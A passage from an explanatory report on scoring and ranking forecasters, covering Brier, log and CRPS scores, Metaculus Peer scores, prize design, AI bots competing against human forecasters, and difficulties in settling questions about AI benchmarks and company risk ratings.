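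*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly treats the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement about how much differences between probabilities matter. It favours the log score for models of extreme weather, where small probabilities are important. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* also deals with rare events, but accepts that the Brier score may be suitable when overconfidence is less dangerous.

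The log score also adds up across independent events, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes. If two independent events both happen, a forecaster who gave them 50% and 40% gets the same total as someone who gave 20% to the two happening together. An organiser can therefore split a question into independent parts without changing the total for forecasters who got every part right. Brier scores don't add up in this way.

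The main practical objection to the logarithmic score is that a forecast of 0% for an event that happens receives an infinite loss. Metaculus prevents this by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The problem is harder to solve when the forecasts have already been made. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) studied a site where people often entered 0% or 100%, and those entries would have had to be changed before taking logarithms. The paper found no good reason to prefer one adjustment over another, so it used Brier scores.

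The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking even when nobody forecasts 0%. Suppose Ana and Chloe each forecast the same ten events, nine of which happen. Ana gives every event a 98% chance, and Chloe gives every event an 81% chance.

| Forecaster | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 98% on each | 0.0964 | 0.41 |
| Chloe, 81% on each | 0.0981 | 0.36 |

Ana wins narrowly on the Brier score because her 98% is closer to the observed 90% than Chloe's 81% is. Chloe wins on log loss because Ana's single miss carried a penalty of 3.9 nats. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves more generally that the two scores can disagree when two forecasts err on opposite sides of the true probability by similar but unequal amounts.

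### Splitting the Brier score

A forecaster can earn a mediocre Brier score because her probabilities are too extreme, because she can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, or because the questions were hard to predict. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these causes. His method requires a set of forecasts, because you can't judge calibration from just one. Suppose Ana answers 20 questions and uses only two probabilities.

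| Ana's forecast | Questions | Happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Her mean Brier score is 0.175. Murphy's formula breaks it down as

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability she gave each group of events and the share of that group that happened. Her gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the term is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2, or 0.025. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share that happened in each group and the share that happened overall. Eight of the 20 events happened, or 40%, and both groups are 30 points from that, so the term is 0.3², or 0.09. The formula subtracts this term because discrimination improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. If a share r of the events happened, it equals r(1 − r), here 0.4 ×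 0.6, or 0.24. The sum is 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.175.

Ben says 40% to every question. Chloe sorts the questions into the same two groups as Ana but says 10% and 70%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which events to expect. Ana is overconfident but knows a great deal, and a reader who noticed her overconfidence could correct her numbers and get Chloe's. It would be harder to turn Ben into a good forecaster. Ana's miscalibration might also be bad luck, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten events a 90% chance each will see seven or fewer happen about 7% of the time.

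The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different contests hard to compare. If only two of the 20 events had happened, uncertainty would be 0.09, and someone who said 10% to everything would have scored 0.09, much better than Chloe's 0.15. A set of questions that nearly always end in No, like some of those FutureSearch's system drafted, will make everyone look good. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters directly only on the same set of questions.

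Murphy's calculation works well for Ana because she used only two round numbers. Most entrants use many different numbers, such as 83%, 84% and 86%, once each. Each forecast then forms its own group, in which the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The formula still adds up, but miscalibration equals the whole Brier score and discrimination equals uncertainty, so splitting the score adds no information about the forecaster. Analysts therefore group nearby forecasts, and their results depend partly on where they set the boundaries between groups.

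*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes a method called CORP that groups forecasts automatically. It merges neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. It then compares three scores: the score of the original forecasts, the score after each forecast is replaced with the observed frequency in its group, and the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. For Ana, these are 0.175, 0.15 and 0.24. Her miscalibration is the first minus the second (0.025), her discrimination is the third minus the second (0.09), and the uncertainty is the third. The original score always equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, none of these terms can be negative, and the method also works with the log score. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) applies the same idea to forecasts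 of numbers.

### Forecasting a number

In a forecast of a number, any exact value, such as 91.3724%, has practically no probability of its own, so the log score uses the height of the forecaster's distribution curve instead. If f is the curve, called a probability density, and x is the outcome, then

log density score = ln f(x).

A higher score is better. Unlike the log score for yes-or-no questions, this score can be positive, because a narrow probability curve can rise above 1. The score also depends on the unit. Writing a benchmark result as 0.91 instead of 91 multiplies every density by 100 and adds 4.6 to every forecaster's score, but the differences between forecasters stay the same.

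The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole distribution. Let F(y) be the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome of y or less. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. For any one value of y, the part inside the integral is an ordinary Brier score for the question "Will the answer be y or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every threshold. Lower is better, and the result is in the same unit as the outcome. If someone names a single number, her CRPS is simply the distance by which she missed. Organisers can therefore compare point predictions with full distributions.

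Suppose Ana and Chloe forecast the best score on benchmark X at the end of the year. Both draw a bell curve centred on 85%. Ana's has a standard deviation of 2 points, so she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the score will be between 83% and 87%. Chloe's is wider, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so she gives the same chance to a score between 79% and 91%.

| | CRPS if the score is 86% | CRPS if it is 91% | Log density if 86% | Log density if 91% |
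|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (narrow) | 0.66 | 4.87 | −1.74 | −6.11 |
| Chloe (wide) | 1.47 | 3.61 | −2.72 | −3.21 |

The CRPS adds up a forecast's Brier scores at all thresholds. Ana gave less than a 1% chance to a score above 90%, and Chloe gave it 20%. If the outcome is 91%, their Brier scores at the 90% threshold are 0.99 for Ana and 0.64 for Chloe. At a threshold of 95%, both do well because neither thought such a high score likely. The totals over all thresholds are the 4.87 for Ana and 3.61 for Chloe in the table.

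Both rules favour Ana if the score is 86% and Chloe if it is 91%, but the margins differ. On the CRPS, Chloe's lead at 91% is about 1.6 times Ana's lead at 86%. On the log density score, it is almost three times as large. Suppose they forecast three similar questions, and the outcome lands one point above their common centre twice and six points above it once. The organisers' choice of rule then decides who wins. Ana has the better average CRPS, at 2.07 to Chloe's 2.18, but Chloe has the better average log density score, at −2.89 to Ana's −3.20.

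*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) finds this pattern more generally, both in theory and in data on Covid-19 deaths, temperatures and retail sales. The log score usually penalizes a distribution that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor, while the CRPS does the opposite. For example, if the correct forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, halving the width adds 0.81 to the expected log loss and doubling it adds 0.32. For the CRPS, halving adds 0.18 and doubling adds 0.37. Reporting the correct width is still best under either rule, but an entrant who isn't sure of it has a reason to err on the wide side under the log score and on the narrow side under the CRPS.

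### Bounds, and events that may never happen

About 0.6% of Chloe's bell curve lies above 100%, where no benchmark score can fall. Platforms deal with this by giving each question a lower and an upper bound. The outcome can't lie beyond a closed bound, so entrants have to fit all their probability inside it. An open bound lets them put some probability beyond it without saying how far beyond. Metaculus used only closed bounds on its older questions, while newer ones can have any combination of open and closed bounds.

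Open bounds are especially useful for dates. The question "When will an AI model first score at least 90% on benchmark X?" might have a range from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, but the event could happen in 2035, or never if people lose interest in the benchmark. An open upper bound lets an entrant who thinks it might not happen by the end of 2029 put, say, 70% of her probability within the range and 30% on "later or never". A closed upper bound would force her to put all of it within those three years.

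If no model has reached 90% by the end of 2029, Metaculus scores her as if she had answered a yes-or-no question about whether the date would fall beyond the bound. She receives ln 0.3, or −1.20. Her forecast can be scored then, even if the event doesn't happen until 2035. The drawback is that someone who expected the event in early 2030 gets the same score as someone who thought it impossible, if both put the same probability beyond the bound.

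The CRPS also needs the upper bound to keep the score finite. If an event never happens, every date by which a forecaster thought it might have happened adds to her penalty, and over unlimited time the total would be infinite. Metaculus rescales the range to a length of 1 for its CRPS calculations, which turns the sum over thresholds into an average. If the entrant spread her 70% evenly over the three years and nothing happened, she would score 0.16.

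Weather forecasters face the same difficulty with rainfall, which is exactly zero on many days and varies over positive values on the rest. Gneiting and Raftery note that the log score can handle this by combining a probability for zero with a density for positive amounts, but they find it more natural to use a rule based on cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS.

### Log density or CRPS

The log density score is "local", meaning that it depends only on the height of the curve at the actual outcome. *Scoring Rules*, an Alignment Forum article, gives an example from football. Two forecasters assign the same probability to the number of goals actually scored in a match, but one of them also assigns substantial probability to numbers far from it. That forecaster gets the same log score as the other but a worse CRPS.

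People disagree about whether such near misses should count. Gneiting and Raftery cite the statistician José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they place near the true value. He also showed that, under some technical conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that does this. Many meteorologists thought near misses should count, and Gneiting and Raftery suggest the CRPS as a possible standard for forecasts of numbers. They think sensitivity to distance is particularly desirable when a distribution has several peaks.

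Metaculus' users objected to the way the CRPS treats forecasts with several peaks. Suppose Chloe believes that the best score will stay at 81% if no new model appears and reach 91% if one does, and puts half her probability on each. Her CRPS is 2.5 if the score is 81% or 91%, but it is also 2.5 if the score is 86%, which she had ruled out. Under the log density score, she would have received a very bad score for 86%. Such forecasts are likely to be common in AI, because much depends on whether a company releases a model before the deadline. But many users in Metaculus' survey also found it odd that a local score, such as the log score, gives no credit for being close. The answers were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score it already used.

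The log density score can also be gamed when the outcome can take only certain values. Scores on a 500-problem benchmark, for example, can only change in steps of 0.2 percentage points. An entrant who puts a tall, thin spike on each possible score gets a very high density wherever the result lands, even if she knows no more than her rivals. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a machine-learning forecasting challenge in 2005. Metaculus caps the height of a curve at about 35 on its rescaled range, and uses probabilities instead of densities for questions it marks as discrete. It also adds a flat layer of 0.01 to every curve so that a very wrong forecast can't produce an unlimited loss.

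*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, May 2023) scored two aggregate forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones about AI. The first, the Community Prediction, is the weighted median described earlier. The second, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to people with better records and then moves the result away from the middle (extremising) to correct for common human biases. On the numerical questions, the Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, so the simpler aggregate did slightly better.

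The Community Prediction was also ahead on log score, with 0.969 against 0.842. A reader had commented that it was 13.1% worse on this measure, because he took lower log scores to be better. One of the analysts replied that higher was better on Metaculus' track-record page, and the reader corrected his comment. The percentage would mean little in any case, since a change of units adds the same amount to both log density scores and so changes their ratio.

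The log score had widened the gap. The analyst's explanation, which fits the example of Ana and Chloe, is that the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the numerical AI questions that went worst, and extremising made it more so. Once a forecast is badly wrong, making it narrower barely changes a CRPS that can't exceed 1, but it can greatly lower the log score. The ranking of the two aggregates reverses on the yes-or-no questions, where the Metaculus Prediction's Brier score of 0.182 beat the Community Prediction's 0.207. But those are different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the scoring rule caused the reversal.

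An organiser can calculate both scores from the same entries with almost no extra work. Publishing both would show whether a winner would also have won under the other score, as long as the organiser announces before the contest opens which one will decide the prizes.

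## Ranking the entrants of an open contest

The forecasters compared so far answered the same questions at the same time. In an open contest, people choose which questions to answer, start on different days, and don't always update their forecasts, so a plain average of their scores is a poor guide to who forecasts best. Someone who answers a single question on its last day, when the news has made the outcome almost certain, can finish with a nearly perfect average.

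### Forecasts made at different times

Metaculus handles timing by averaging each entrant's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. A forecast that stands for two-thirds of the period gets two-thirds of the weight. The Baseline score, which appeared briefly in the previous section, compares an entrant with someone who gives every outcome the same probability. If p is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, then on a yes-or-no question

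Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2.

With N possible answers, 1/N replaces 0.5 and ln N replaces ln 2. When the answer is a number or a date, the formula is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln f(x) − ln u) / 2,

where f(x) is the height of her curve at the outcome and u is the height of a flat curve. The value of u is 1 if both bounds are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are, because the flat forecast keeps 5% for the region beyond each open bound. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 so that the two kinds of question give similar scores on average.

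Suppose a question is open for 90 days and the event happens. Ana forecasts 50% for the first 30 days, which scores 0, and 80% for the other 60, which scores +68. Her time-averaged score is +45. Ben makes his first forecast, also 80%, with ten days left. Metaculus counts the time before an entrant's first forecast as 0, so he gets a ninth of 68, or about +8. If the organisers scored only final forecasts, Ana and Ben would tie.

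Questions that can end early need a further rule. A question on whether any model will reach 90% on benchmark X this year could resolve Yes in March, but it cannot resolve No until the year ends. If organisers averaged scores only over the days before the answer was known, entrants could gain by forecasting 99% at first, when an early ending could only mean Yes, and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of losing his job at this week's performance review and, if he survives it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards, with an expected score of +36. Forecasting 99% in the first week raises that to +68. Metaculus therefore scores the days between an early answer and the scheduled close as 0. With those zeros, the expected score is +56 for the honest forecast and +48 for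 the one that starts at 99%.

In AI contests, this rule gives little weight to early breakthroughs, which may be the events that best separate the forecasters who saw them coming from those who didn't. If a model passes the threshold one month into a year-long question, a forecaster who said 90% from the first day gets only +7.

### Skipping questions and copying the crowd

When a contest ranks people by average Brier score, they gain by avoiding hard questions, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Suppose Chloe has an average of 0.16 and a new question has a 30% chance of Yes. Even if she knows that chance exactly, her expected Brier score on the question is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so she should expect it to worsen her average. The same is true of any question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%. If she enters a forecast between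 40% and 60%, her average gets worse whichever way the question resolves.

The organisers could rank forecasters by the average gap between their scores and the crowd's, but a good forecaster would then gain by skipping easy questions. If the crowd says 5% and she is certain that the answer is No, she can beat its Brier score by only 0.0025. In Sempere and Lawsen's experience, good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering that question would lower her average.

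Metaculus uses a Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between an entrant's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the probabilities that the other entrants gave to the actual outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69. Ben and Chloe average −0.60, so Ana's Peer score is 100 × (−0.22 + 0.60), or +38. Ben gets −5 and Chloe −33. The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

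Metaculus also averages Peer scores over time, and they can differ greatly from Baseline scores. In the first section's calendar for benchmark X, Ana's Baseline score for the year is −7, because she spent much of it below 50% on an event that happened. But Ben forecast 15% throughout, so Ana's Peer score is +44, behind Chloe's +86.

Peer scores adjust for question difficulty, since a hard question usually lowers everyone's log score. They also depend on who else enters. An average of +10 is harder to earn against professionals than against casual visitors, and a dishonest entrant could raise her own score by submitting bad forecasts from extra accounts.

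In its tournaments, Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their Peer scores and gives 0 for a question they didn't answer, so entrants don't gain by skipping a question on which they expect to beat the others. However, they can also gain on questions they know nothing about, by copying the average forecast. In the example above, the average is 63%, and a fourth entrant who copied it would get +2 if the event happened and +7 if it didn't. Sempere and Lawsen prove the same result for Brier scores. It holds because both rules penalise large errors disproportionately. Metaculus' own aggregate averages a Peer score of +14.8, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and has ranked in the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016.

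Copying also makes the aggregate slower to change, because people who copy it seldom return to update their forecasts. Many tournaments discourage copying by hiding the aggregate at first. Some rank people only by the forecasts in place when the organisers reveal it, which Metaculus calls a "spot" score. An entrant who stays at 50% until then gains nothing by copying the aggregate afterwards.

Scoring forecasters against each other gives them a reason to withhold useful information. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, have no written explanation.

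### Adjusting for difficulty

A Peer score requires several people to answer the same question. But ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems forecast, has to compare systems that were released many months apart and may have no questions in common. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Half come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and a program generates the rest from regularly updated data, including share prices and economic statistics.

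ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a question from a forecasting platform, the estimate is the Brier score of the platform's own price or aggregate forecast. For other questions, it comes from a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster term and a question term, with all the terms estimated together. Suppose Ana averages 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and Chloe averages 0.18 on questions where it scored 0.20. Their adjusted scores are 0.05 and −0.02. Lower scores are better, so Chloe ranks above Ana despite her worse raw score.

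The institute tested several methods on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The adjustment works best if an entrant's errors grow as fast as the market's on harder questions. In the real data, Dominus found that they grow only about two-thirds as fast, so an entrant who gets harder questions receives some credit she hasn't earned.

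ForecastBench now displays these scores as a "Brier Index", equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, at first called the index strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the linear rule, which rewards forecasts of 0% or 100%, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. This does not affect the ranking, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

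### What a prize for first place does

Even a strictly proper score can reward dishonest forecasts if only the winner gets paid. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose Ana and Chloe are the only entrants in a contest with one question. Ana believes the chance of Yes is 80% and expects Chloe to enter 90%. If Ana honestly enters 80%, she wins only if the answer is No.

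| Ana's forecast | Her chance of winning | Her expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 0.16 |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 80% | 0.18 |

Exaggerating worsens Ana's expected score but quadruples her chance of winning the prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler studied this kind of contest in 2007, with two forecasters who cared about both their own score and beating each other. Such forecasters typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

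Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This made sense for him, but it gave the organisers forecasts designed to win prizes, and part of his effort went into predicting other people instead of basketball.

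Even when every entrant forecasts honestly, luck can decide who wins a large contest, because many entrants each have a chance of a lucky high score. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows by simulation that the winner of a tournament with many entrants is less likely than most people would guess to be one of the few best forecasters.

The most direct remedy is to pay each entrant in proportion to their score, plus a constant to keep payments positive. Organisers rarely do this, partly because many small payments are a nuisance and a single large prize attracts more attention. Metaculus divides its prize pools in proportion to the square of each entrant's summed Peer score, and entrants with a negative sum get nothing. Three entrants with sums of 300, 200 and 100 would get about 64%, 29% and 7% of the pool.

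Squaring scores still rewards some risk-taking, since the expected square of a score equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. An exaggerated forecast usually lowers the expected value and raises the variance. As the number of independent questions grows, the squared expected value grows with the square of that number, while the variance grows only in proportion to it, so exaggeration eventually stops helping. This fits Metaculus' claim that the method is "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions.

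Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine a single winner. Such a contest has only a few possible results, while an entrant can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to her forecast can't affect whether she wins. They therefore propose a lottery. With n entrants and Brier scores, each one's chance of the prize is

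1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier score of the others − her own Brier score).

In the example, Ana would estimate her chance of winning at about 50.5% if she was honest and 49.4% if she entered 95%. Entrants do best by being honest, but the lottery hardly distinguishes between good and bad forecasters. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time.

A second design holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win. AI questions often depend on the same few model releases, so the most accurate entrant would probably be much less certain to win an AI contest. Both designs need a bounded score, which rules out the log score. Sharing the prize pool widely is probably more practical for most organisers.

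### Paying through prices

A market can pay people for their forecasts without a separate scoring formula. A trader who thinks a contract is too cheap has a reason to keep buying until the price matches her probability, she runs out of money, or she is unwilling to risk more. But she can buy only if someone will sell, and an obscure AI question may have no sellers.

In the early 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a solution called the market scoring rule. A sponsor sets a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. When the question resolves, each forecaster receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Hanson's best-known version uses the log score. Suppose the market starts at 50% and pays one dollar for each point of Baseline score.

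| Trader | Moves the probability | Payment if Yes | Payment if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | from 50% to 80% | +$67.80 | −$132.20 |
| Ben | from 80% to 60% | −$41.50 | +$100.00 |
| Chloe | from 60% to 90% | +$58.50 | −$200.00 |
| Total | from 50% to 90% | +$84.80 | −$232.20 |

Ana can't change the score of the forecast she replaces, so she maximises her expected payment by entering what she believes. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first probability to the last, which is never more than $100 here, however many people trade. Repeating the current probability earns nothing, whereas copying the crowd earns a positive Peer score. In practice, a program usually sells contracts at prices that produce the same payments. The rule is proper only for someone who trades once, because a trader who plans to return may gain by misleading the others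 first.

A price gives readers a forecast before the outcome is known, whereas a score can only be calculated afterwards. The price also reflects how much people are willing to stake. But it reveals little about any individual's forecast, since someone who buys at 67 shows only that she thinks the chance is higher than that. Profits are also hard to interpret as a measure of skill. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, while his firm missed the top five in that summer's Metaculus Cup. FutureSearch came fifth in the Cup and had made 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio since June. The size of their bets probably explains much of the difference.

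People can also move a price with false information. Sempere and Lawsen describe how an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll in 2017 that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. The group denied that it had meant to move the market.

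### AI systems as contestants

Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments for bots, AI programs that research and answer questions without human help. It compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site. To avoid picking bots that were just lucky, it selects them by their results on questions the professionals don't answer. It then combines each team's forecasts and calculates a Peer score with the other team as the only opponent, so 0 means the teams did equally well.

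| Period | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave about 1.2 times as much probability as the bots to what happened. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) found no clear trend in the first three rounds, and the intervals are wide enough that the gap could have been constant through mid-2025. The change in 2026 is much larger. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of that year's 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by bigger margins. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

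In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning a gap as large as the observed one would be common if the two were equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions. The institute cautions that many of the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

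Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that one leading model, GPT-4.5, shared no questions with the superforecasters. The institute plans to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

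Another objection is that ForecastBench shows entrants market prices, so a high score on market questions may depend heavily on the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price unchanged. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did reliably better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters saw prices too, so these results don't settle who is better.

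An AI forecast can be useful even if it is less accurate than the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the system it describes was less accurate than market prices, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. The report also claims that the system matches superforecasters on ForecastBench. Metaculus distrusts that comparison in *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) because the answers to the questions were already known, and a system searching the web might find them by accident.

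Live contests avoid that problem. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth in the seasonal tournament, which had hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only about four months.

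Rankings in the Cup also depend on participation. In summer 2025 a Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 entrants, but only 51 of them had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those 51. Winning outright is much stronger evidence of skill, because the winner has to beat even the entrants who answered most of the questions.

Success in these contests doesn't show that a system can forecast AI progress. The spring 2026 bot tournament covered 17 categories, including elections, sport and AI. Its AI questions included whether OpenAI would file to go public. Metaculus published separate results for yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions, but not for AI questions. The announcement of parity on ForecastBench and the report on the Cup don't include a separate AI score either. The scores on 152 AI questions in the previous section are for the combined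 forecasts of Metaculus' forecasters.

Skill on the mixed questions may not carry over to questions about AI progress. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved No, and in its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most short questions about politics or economics, but a bot that followed it could do badly on a question about a benchmark whose best score was rising quickly.

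## Settling the question when the date arrives

Organisers can't calculate these scores until an administrator has settled the questions. This is usually quick, but with AI questions, a company may change its policies or researchers may find faults in a benchmark while a question is open, or even after it has closed. AI Digest's survey on 2025, described in the first section, had several such problems with only 11 questions.

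### A category that disappeared

At the end of 2024, OpenAI rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report a higher rating in each area by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scheme with one that tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion and said it would handle those risks by other means, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

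Two of the four questions had already come out Yes by then. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the other two, on persuasion and CBRN, would settle as "ambiguous". The organisers annulled the persuasion question but eventually settled the CBRN question as Yes. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard for a high rating, which included helping people with only basic training to create a CBRN threat.

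Both decisions are defensible, but neither follows directly from the wording. The persuasion question was whether OpenAI would report a high rating for persuasion by 31 December. OpenAI never did, so read literally, the answer was No, and the median forecast of 40% would have received a Brier score of 0.16. The CBRN question required a high CBRN rating for a Yes, but the category that replaced CBRN leaves out radiological and nuclear threats. The median forecast of 30% scores 0.49 with a Yes answer, but would not have been scored under the May announcement.

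When a company changes a category that a question depends on, the organisers must choose a replacement or annul the question. If they decide after seeing the outcome, they can change a ranking without meaning to. It would be safer to decide as soon as the company announces the change, while the outcome is still unknown.

### Partial, late and outdated evidence

RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The survey asked for the best average on the original seven tasks, but the score used to settle the question, 1.13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five. Gemini's average over all seven would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the missing two, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5 on them. Epoch AI also thinks Claude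 Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have beaten Gemini if anyone had tested them.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Epoch first reported a best score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Binksmith and colleagues note that computer science students had averaged 72.4% on the original tasks. The correction would therefore have changed the answer from No to Yes on a question about whether AI would match the students.

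OSWorld's maintainers also replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and kept editing the instructions afterwards. About a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data. The 24.5% that forecasters saw at the start and the 72.6% at the end are therefore scores on different tests. The survey avoided this problem on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by limiting the question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024.

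An outdated starting value doesn't prevent settlement, but it can mislead forecasters. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning a month's revenue multiplied by 12. It gave the current total as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the outdated total and $19.2 billion from the true one. Both forecasts would have been far too low, since the final figure was $30.4 billion, but part of the first error would have come from the organisers' outdated figure.

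Then xAI bought the social network X, which brought in revenue unrelated to AI. Binksmith and colleagues decided to estimate xAI's AI-related revenue. This kept to the question's purpose, but its wording asked for "publicly reported" revenues.

The survey's question on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took its starting and final scores from different testers. OpenAI reported the starting score, about 24% for its o3 model. Epoch reported the final score of 40.7%, but its own best result for o3 was only 18.7%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software, and it also used 180 problems while Epoch used 290. A forecaster who correctly predicted the rise in Epoch's score and added it to 24% would have forecast about 46% rather than 40.7%.

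### Benchmarks with faulty problems

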